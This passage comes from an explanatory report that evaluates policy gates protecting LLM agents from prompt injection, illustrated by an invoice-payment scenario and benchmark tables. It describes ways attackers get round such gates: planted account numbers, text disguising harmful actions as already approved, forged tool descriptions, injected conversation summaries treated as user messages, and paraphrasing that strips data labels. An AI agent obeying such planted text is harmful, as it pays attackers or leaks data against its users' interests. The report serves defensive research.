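Even if the gate also stops all ten attacks, only one block in 501 is correct. If staff spent two minutes checking each block, the checks would take 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 21 people. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

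These rates are close to what a real product achieves. gu-log (2026), summarising Anthropic's tests of auto mode in its coding agent, gives a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. The classifier's first stage had flagged 8.5%. At 0.4%, a million legitimate calls would still produce 4,000 false blocks.

False blocks also add up within a task. If a task takes 20 tool calls and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a false block, 9.5% of tasks will meet at least one:

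1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095

Sending every blocked call to a person is unlikely to help much, because someone who has to review 501 blocks to find one attack will probably stop checking carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same fatigue among users who approve every command.

A gate placed at a narrower step makes fewer false blocks even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose 10,000 of the million calls are payments, and all ten attacks are among them. A gate that checks only payments will wrongly block about 50 calls a day instead of 5,000, and one block in six will be correct.

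### Measured trade-offs

Two recent gates for general-purpose agents have different effects on legitimate work. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorises an action. A document can suggest an action but can't authorise one. The gate can allow the action, ask the user, run it in isolation or block it.

Qin and colleagues tested it on DTAP-150, which has 100 malicious and 50 legitimate tasks in areas such as finance and law. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, the gate cut the ASR from 18% to 6% (12 fewer successful attacks), but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 94% to 76% (nine fewer tasks). The tradeoff was much better on AgentTrap, which tests agents against malicious add-ons. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ASR fell from 36.3% to 5.5%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell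 only from 88% to 84%.

Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Let q be the share of tasks in which somebody attacks, ΔA the fall in ASR, ΔB the fall in benign utility, H the cost of a successful attack and C the cost of a failed legitimate task. The gate saves more than it costs if:

q × ΔA × H > (1 − q) × ΔB × C

If one task in 1,000 is under attack, the Haiku result on DTAP-150 justifies the gate only when a successful attack costs the firm more than about 1,500 times as much as a failed task. For a firm that loses $3 of the bookkeeper's time on each failed task, that threshold is about $4,500 per successful attack. With the AgentTrap result, the threshold falls to about 130 times the cost of a failed task, or $390.

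Qin and colleagues also tried putting AIRGuard's policy in the model's prompt without enforcing it. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, this lowered the ASR from 22% to 17% and didn't reduce the share of legitimate tasks completed. Enforcing the policy lowered the ASR to 4%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 86% to 75%.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this loss by limiting the risk that builds up over a whole task. It takes firm limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend, and blocks any call that breaks them. It also learns from records of similar tasks which tools the agent normally needs, how many calls it makes and how much text it processes. It blocks unexpected tools, but treats the number of calls and amount of text as softer limits.

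By default, each soft limit is the level that 95% of past legitimate runs stayed under, so blocking every run that exceeds it would stop about one legitimate run in 20. RATION instead holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises the limit by half, so that the agent can continue if it still needs to.

On the larger DTap benchmark, with GPT-5.4 as the agent, RATION reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% and barely changed the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed. On the same benchmark, AgentDojo's tool filter lowered the attack success rate to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 29.0% of legitimate tasks.

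| Gate and test | ASR without gate | ASR with gate | Benign utility without gate | Benign utility with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo Slack | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| AIRGuard, DTAP-150, Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 6% | 94% | 76% |
| AIRGuard, AgentTrap, Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 88% | 84% |
| RATION, DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
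| Tool filter, DTap | 38.7% | 11.2% | 80.7% | 29.0% |

Only the two DTap rows can be compared directly, because the other tests use different attacks or models. Du and colleagues, who work at the AI search company Perplexity, ran the comparison themselves. They also had many records of similar tasks from the same benchmark, which a firm installing its first assistant would not have.

RATION's controls differed in how much they reduced the attack success rate (ASR). In DTap's telecom tasks, the limits on single actions reduced the ASR from 42.3% to 17.2%. Adding limits on totals brought it to 14.7%, and adding the list of expected tools brought it to 6.4%. The soft limits didn't reduce it further there, but on another benchmark, AgentDyn, they cut it from 5.9% to 1.4%.

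### Attacking again

When the firm replays the 100 attacks on the bookkeeper's assistant with the recipient check on, 15 still succeed (the ten deletions and the five false answers). But real attackers would stop sending new account numbers once those no longer worked. They might put more effort into false answers, or look for a way onto the supplier list. The firm needs to test the assistant against new attacks to find out how much safer the check has made it.

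Du and colleagues used attack results from the telecom tasks to decide where to add a check to RATION. The original attacks succeeded in 6.4% of cases. An automated search that used knowledge of RATION and feedback from the agent's runs raised the rate to 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks had moved to the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treated as trustworthy. The researchers added a check that restores the trusted descriptions before each run, and the rate fell to 1.2%.

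NOMOS may have a similar gap, because its banking rule trusts the transaction history. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker who could create an entry there, for example by sending the user a small payment, might become an approved recipient. AgentDojo's attacks can't create transactions, so the 0% attack success rate doesn't measure this risk.

The attacks that still succeed against a gate can show what kind of repair it needs. On AgentTrap, Qin and colleagues traced every attack that still succeeded against two GPT models. AIRGuard let through 17 attacks, and in 11 of those it failed to recognise the decisive action as risky. ARGUS, another gate, let through 43, and in 22 of those it blocked part of the attack but the agent went on to complete it. AIRGuard mainly needs to get better at identifying risky single actions, while ARGUS needs a way to stop the rest of an attack after the first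 block.

Testers should also check whether each recorded success did any harm. When Yu and colleagues attacked Llama in the Slack suite with the gate on, AgentDojo reported an attack success rate of 10.5%, or 11 cases. In all 11, the attacker's goal was to add an outsider to the workspace and later remove them. The gate refused all of those calls, but AgentDojo scores that goal by the calls the agent attempts, so it counted the 11 cases as successes.

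## How gates hold up against attackers who know about them

The search that more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR) against RATION used knowledge of how that gate worked. Detectors have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them, and many researchers expect policy gates to do better. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, state this expectation as the hypothesis that a gate enforcing fixed rules outside the model is harder for an adaptive attacker to defeat than a detector. They call such gates "out-of-band" because the check happens outside the text channel the attacker can write in.

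### Why rewording should not help

However a fraudster words a false invoice, the firm's payee check looks only at the account number. The difference from a detector is clearer with the ASR split into two factors:

ASR = h × g

Here h is the share of cases in which the agent proposes the harmful call, and g is the share of those calls that the gate allows. A better-written attack can raise h against any system, and it can also raise g if the gate is a detector that reads the attacker's text. It can't raise g for the payee check, so if g is 0 there, the fraudster gets nothing even from an assistant that obeys every planted instruction. The best evidence for this so far comes from NOMOS, which blocked every call containing the attacker's account or password in the banking tests.

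In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a system's resources. He required that the system always invoke it, that it be tamperproof, and that it be small enough to verify. Narisetty and colleagues judge policy gates by these requirements, and the gates can fail all three.

A program that compares account numbers is easy to verify, but its rules may still be wrong, especially if a language model writes them. The wording of an attack can't directly change what Progent's gate allows, but it may lead the model that updates the gate's rules to add a permission.

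The attacker may also be able to forge what the gate reads. Gates that track data depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues note that a user who pastes a stranger's text into a request gives that text the user's authority. Labels can also get lost. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) tested a gate that tracks sensitive data by its exact wording. When the attacker had the model paraphrase the data, the labels disappeared, and 23.0% of attacks still reached their goal.

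Some attacks, such as those that use the unchecked paths in *guardscope*, never cross an enforcement point. Information can also leak through side channels, without a forbidden call. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels against its own system, one of which uses errors that the attacker triggers.

Even a gate that meets all of Anderson's requirements can't stop harm within the authority the user has granted. A dishonest supplier who is already on the firm's list can send an inflated invoice, and the payee check will let the payment through. The same problem arises when a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, because the outside text has to determine the action. Designers usually have the agent ask the user to approve such actions, but the attacker can then try to deceive the user. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open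 problem for these gates.

### An outside test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on out-of-band gates. They tested Progent on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, pairing each task with every attacker goal in its suite. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote and updated Progent's rules. Progent's designers had used the much larger GPT-4o for that job.

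The adaptive attack targeted the model that updates the rules. Its planted text presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already approved, to try to get the model to add a permission for it. The researchers ran everything three times.

| Suite | ASR without a gate | ASR with Progent, standard attack | ASR with Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
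| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The Workspace suite provides no evidence about Progent, because the small model ignored the planted text there even without a gate. Leaving that suite out would raise the three means to about 39%, 6% and 4%, so Progent still makes a large difference.

The comparison between the two attacks is much less certain. The percentages correspond to four and eight successes in 216 banking runs, and 13 and five in 120 Slack runs. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise made the planted text less persuasive to the agent. If so, the attack may have raised g slightly but lowered h by more, and the ASR alone can't separate the two effects. The three runs gave very similar results, but they used the same cases, so they don't show what a different attack would achieve.

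Narisetty and colleagues describe the result as one small-scale data point, from a weak model and a single attack template. They didn't try a gradient search or an attack that used only permitted actions. In this setup, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and made the system use about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Their paper criticises the field for testing policy gates on fixed attack sets, the method that had made detectors look strong. The criticism is largely fair. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) observes that several enforcement systems, including Progent, were each introduced with their own benchmark. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks in ClawSentry's published tests was written with knowledge of its rules. But the claim that every out-of-band defence has faced only fixed attacks is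 too strong, and the same paper corrects it. Progent's designers had already attacked its rule-updating model, with GPT-4o as the agent, and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

### AutoDojo's attacks on ten defences

*AutoDojo* covers many more defences, but its attacker knows less. The attacker has a general idea of the kinds of defence an agent might use, but doesn't know which one is running or what the user will ask. Over six rounds, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes an attack text, is told how many cases it succeeded in, and writes another. This tests whether a defence holds up when the attack is repeatedly revised, which is only part of what an informed attacker could do.

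The main test has 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Benign utility is measured without attacks.

| Defence | Type | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt-based | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt-based | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
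| PromptGuard | Detection-based | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Detection-based | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Detection-based | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Detection-based | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | System-level | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System-level | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

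The prompt-based defences were weak against both attacks. Three of the four detectors did well against the fixed attack but worse against AutoDojo. PIGuard went from letting through no attacks to letting through 28.0%, and the other two let through at least twice as many as before. In one successful attack on PIGuard, the planted text looked like an ordinary bill with new payment details. No sentence in it read as an instruction to the agent, so the detector passed it unchanged and the agent paid. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50.0% for adaptive attacks on defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks, although on only 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability.

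The system-level defences restrict the agent's actions, and their ASRs stayed below 8% under AutoDojo. Only DRIFT's ASR rose. It uses a language model during the run to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. ROPE blocks a sensitive argument if its value comes from outside content instead of the user. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

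AutoDojo has to return a newly written text even if one of the old texts it started from worked better, so Progent's fall from 8.2% to 7.7% doesn't mean that adapting the attack made it weaker. A real attacker would use the better old text, so 8.2% is the better estimate of the risk. For Progent and DRIFT, AutoDojo also ran its search against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test, which probably made its attacks less effective.

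Progent did worse on a second benchmark, AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 6.7% of legitimate tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% without a defence, and AutoDojo still succeeded in 12.7% of cases. With ROPE, the agent completed 43.3% of legitimate tasks, and attacks succeeded in 2.9% of cases. Four of AutoDojo's six researchers also helped design ROPE, so an outside test of that result would be useful.

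Claude Haiku 4.5 was too resistant to the attacks for a useful test of the defences. With no defence in place, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases and AutoDojo in 1.8%.

More information didn't always produce a better attack. When the researchers gave AutoDojo's search PIGuard's scores and the reason each text had failed, its ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The search focused more on evading the detector and produced texts that the agent was less likely to follow. Narisetty and colleagues suspect the same trade-off in their attack on Progent. A test can therefore give an attacker full knowledge of a defence and still underestimate what a skilled attacker would do with it.

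### How precisely the user states the task

*AutoDojo* also sorts user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests give the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one included in the request. Others give the action but leave details open, such as paying a bill saved in a file. The least precise requests leave the action open too, such as doing everything on an online to-do list.

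| Defence (GPT-4o-mini) | Everything stated | Details left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

These are AutoDojo's attack success rates (ASR). The ASR rises as the request becomes less precise, both without a defence and with a detector. An attacker can write a planted task as an ordinary item on a to-do list, so a detector that looks for out-of-place instructions has little to find. The last column comes from only four user tasks (24 cases), so its exact figures are unreliable. Two of AgentDyn's three suites showed the same pattern.

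The system-level defences stayed near or below 10% in every column, partly because Progent and DRIFT often permit only reading when the request doesn't name an action. This stops an attacker's item on the to-do list, but it may also stop the user's items. The bookkeeper's usual request, to pay this morning's invoice, belongs in the middle column. The firm can make the request more precise by having the bookkeeper name the supplier and the amount.

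### What the designers' own attackers could change

Gate designers know best how to attack their own gates, but they also decide what the attacker can control. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, let the attacker falsify the tool descriptions that a gate relies on. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026), in *CAGE*, allow small errors in the records a gate reads. In *APEX* (2026), the gate fixes the agent's permissions before any outside content arrives, and the attacker writes that content. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, study an attacker who can tamper with the stored record of a long conversation.

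| Gate | What the attacker could change | What the attacker could not change |
|---|---|---|
| ContractGuard (Iyer and Suresh Babu) | A tool's declared requirements, effects, risk level and permissions, and what it does when it runs | The gate, trusted signatures, a trusted copy of the tool descriptions |
| CAGE | Any text the model reads; the gate's record within set limits | The record beyond those limits, for example by inventing an identity |
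| APEX | Anything the agent reads through a registered tool, and stored data | The user's request, the list of registered tools, the gate |
| Fei and colleagues' gate | Documents, and saved messages that the attacker can copy, reorder, replay or delete | The user's original messages, the gate's keys and counters |

ContractGuard protects an earlier gate that hides dangerous tools from the agent unless the task needs them. If the bookkeeper asks for a summary of an email, the assistant doesn't get the payment tool. The gate selects tools by using their descriptions to find the best-scoring series of steps to the goal. An attacker who relabels the payment tool as low-risk gains nothing, because paying somebody doesn't help produce a summary. But an attacker who falsely declares that the tool can produce the summary in one step gets the gate to offer it.

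ContractGuard checks who signed each tool's description, compares the description with a trusted copy and, when the tool runs, discards any effects the description doesn't declare. Iyer and Suresh Babu tested it in a simplified simulation with a finite number of possible false descriptions, and tried them all. None succeeded against the full system, even though the simulated agent obeyed every planted instruction. Each partial version of the system failed against at least one. The search also exposed a gap in an early design, which accepted a description with a trusted signature after the attacker had emptied its list of required permissions. A complete search is stronger evidence than a sample of attacks, but only for the kinds of changes included in the simulation. Tests on six commercial and open models were consistent with the simulation's results.

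CAGE covers errors in the data behind a decision. Suppose a payment may go ahead if its risk score is at most 0.60 under a credit check, or at most 0.52 under a stricter sanctions check. The record shows a credit check and a score of 0.46, but the score could be off by 0.10 and the record might have come from the sanctions check. A gate that tests each error separately would allow the payment, because 0.56 is within the credit limit and 0.46 is within the sanctions limit. But if both the score and the source are wrong, the true score could be 0.56 against a limit of 0.52, so the payment should not go ahead.

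CAGE allows an action a only if it is safe for every record z′ within the permitted distance of the record z that the gate can see, a set written B(z):

Allow(z, a) = 1 ⇒ Safe(z′, a) = 1 for every z′ in B(z)

If the policy is written as exact rules, CAGE can prove that the policy itself would still allow the action for every record in the set. If the gate is a learned model, CAGE can prove this only about the model. The model could be consistently wrong, so Delattre and colleagues separately measure how well it matches the policy. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) shows that learned action gates can also change a correct decision when an attacker adds text irrelevant to the policy. CAGE's gate never reads the attacker's text, but that text can still influence which action the agent proposes.

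APEX turns the user's request into a fixed list of permitted actions and allowed sources for each argument. It also plants unique markers in outside content. If a marker turns up in a proposed action, the agent has used information that the request didn't authorise. The APEX paper reports an attack success rate of 0% on five benchmarks and 0.56% on a sixth, and 0% under three adaptive attacks covering ordinary tools, tool servers and add-on skills. But when several values would satisfy the request, a language model chooses among them, so the guarantee depends on the model choosing correctly. APEX also doesn't cover harm from actions the user has authorised, such as sending an email reply whose content the attacker supplies.

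### When a summary speaks for the user

Fei and colleagues found a way to feed false information to a gate without breaking any of its rules. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from that summary. The researchers recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and in every case the software inserted the summary as if the user had written it. A gate that derives permissions from the user's latest message may therefore derive them partly from an attacker's text.

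In one scenario used to test Progent, the user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker's notice contains a different account number, written as plain data with no instruction. After the software summarises the conversation, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. With GPT-4o writing the rules, Progent permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). With GPT-5.5, it did so in 59% of cases. When the rules came from the user's own words, Progent never permitted the payment with either model.

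By default, Progent writes its rules once per session, so a later summary wouldn't affect them. Fei and colleagues had it write new rules for each request because the agent completed the second task in 41 of 60 sessions that way, but in only seven of 60 with fixed rules. Their result therefore applies to a more useful but more exposed version of Progent.

Better summaries are unlikely to fix the problem. Leading models flagged the attacker's text in 219 of the 220 summaries that retained an account or address from a planted instruction, but rarely flagged plain data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any gate that reads text without knowing who wrote it. Let p_L be the chance that the gate permits a payment to the account in a genuine record, and p_A the chance for a forged record. Then:

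p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how well the two kinds of text can be told apart statistically, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the forgery is perfect, the distance is 0 and the gate has to permit both kinds equally often. A policy gate that takes its rules from such text has the same basic weakness as a detector.

Their own gate attaches a cryptographic code to each user message when it arrives. After a summary, the gate checks that every message is present, unaltered and in the original order, and derives permissions only from those messages. If any check fails, it permits nothing. An attacker can therefore block the agent's work but can't add a permission.

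Fei and colleagues tried eight attacks on this gate, each on 76 banking conversations. In all 608 trials, the gate either received exactly the user's messages or permitted nothing. Versions of the gate that lacked a check failed. For example, one that didn't count the messages accepted a record from which the attacker had removed a cancellation. These trials are good evidence that the software implements its design correctly, but they repeat the same eight attacks and aren't 608 independent attempts by a creative attacker.

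The gate helps little when the user relies on a document for the account number, because the number then isn't in the user's messages. When the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay this morning's invoice, the firm still needs its supplier list or some proof that the invoice came from the timber merchant.

### How many adaptive tests there have been

Several groups have published adaptive tests of policy-based monitors, though Toyoda and colleagues wrongly wrote in November 2026 that the study by Narisetty and colleagues was the only one. Narisetty and colleagues describe earlier tests by Progent's designers, and *AutoDojo* covers Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE. The designers of NOMOS, RATION and several gates in this section also ran adaptive tests.

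Most designers' tests of policy gates use an attacker who knows the gate, but the designers choose the attacks and what counts as trusted. *AutoDojo* tests Progent and CaMeL independently, but its attacker doesn't know which of them is running. Narisetty and colleagues, who are also independent, target a known weakness but use only one attack template. None of these tests combines independent attackers, full knowledge of the gate's rules and a large search budget, as the tests that broke the detectors did. The low attack success rates against policy gates are encouraging, but they come from easier tests than the detectors faced.

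### What a gate test should report

A reader needs at least six pieces of information to interpret a test of a gate. The right-hand column gives an invented report on the firm's payee check.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker knows about the gate, and what feedback each attempt gives | Has read the rule but not the supplier list; learns only whether the money arrives |
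| Budget | Attempts per case, search method, attacking model or people | 15 invoices per case, revised by a named model after each failure |
| Coverage | Which routes to the harm cross the gate | Calls to the payment tool, but not payments through a web browser |
| ASR | Successes and cases, with the rule for success | 0 of 144 cases; any payment to an unlisted account counts |
| Benign utility | Legitimate tasks completed with and without the gate | 11 of 16 with the gate, 12 of 16 without |
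| False blocks | Legitimate actions that the gate stopped | 6 of 300 genuine payments |

Testers should report the number of harmful calls that reached the gate alongside the attack success rate, because a rate of zero means little if the assistant never proposed a harmful payment. They can avoid this problem by using an agent that always obeys the attacker, as Iyer and Suresh Babu did.

A coverage report has to list the routes by name, because a single percentage could hide the one an attacker would use. It should also identify the inputs the test treated as trustworthy, such as the firm's supplier list.

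An evaluation should report false blocks separately from both benign utility and missed attacks. After a false block, the agent may finish the task another way, leaving utility unchanged, or the one block may ruin a long task. In Azizi and colleagues' tests of learned gates, one small model wrongly allowed only 0.7% of prompt injections, the lowest figure in the comparison, but it also blocked every legitimate message. If a gate sends doubtful actions to a person, the evaluation should count those requests too, since the person may approve a fraudulent payment.
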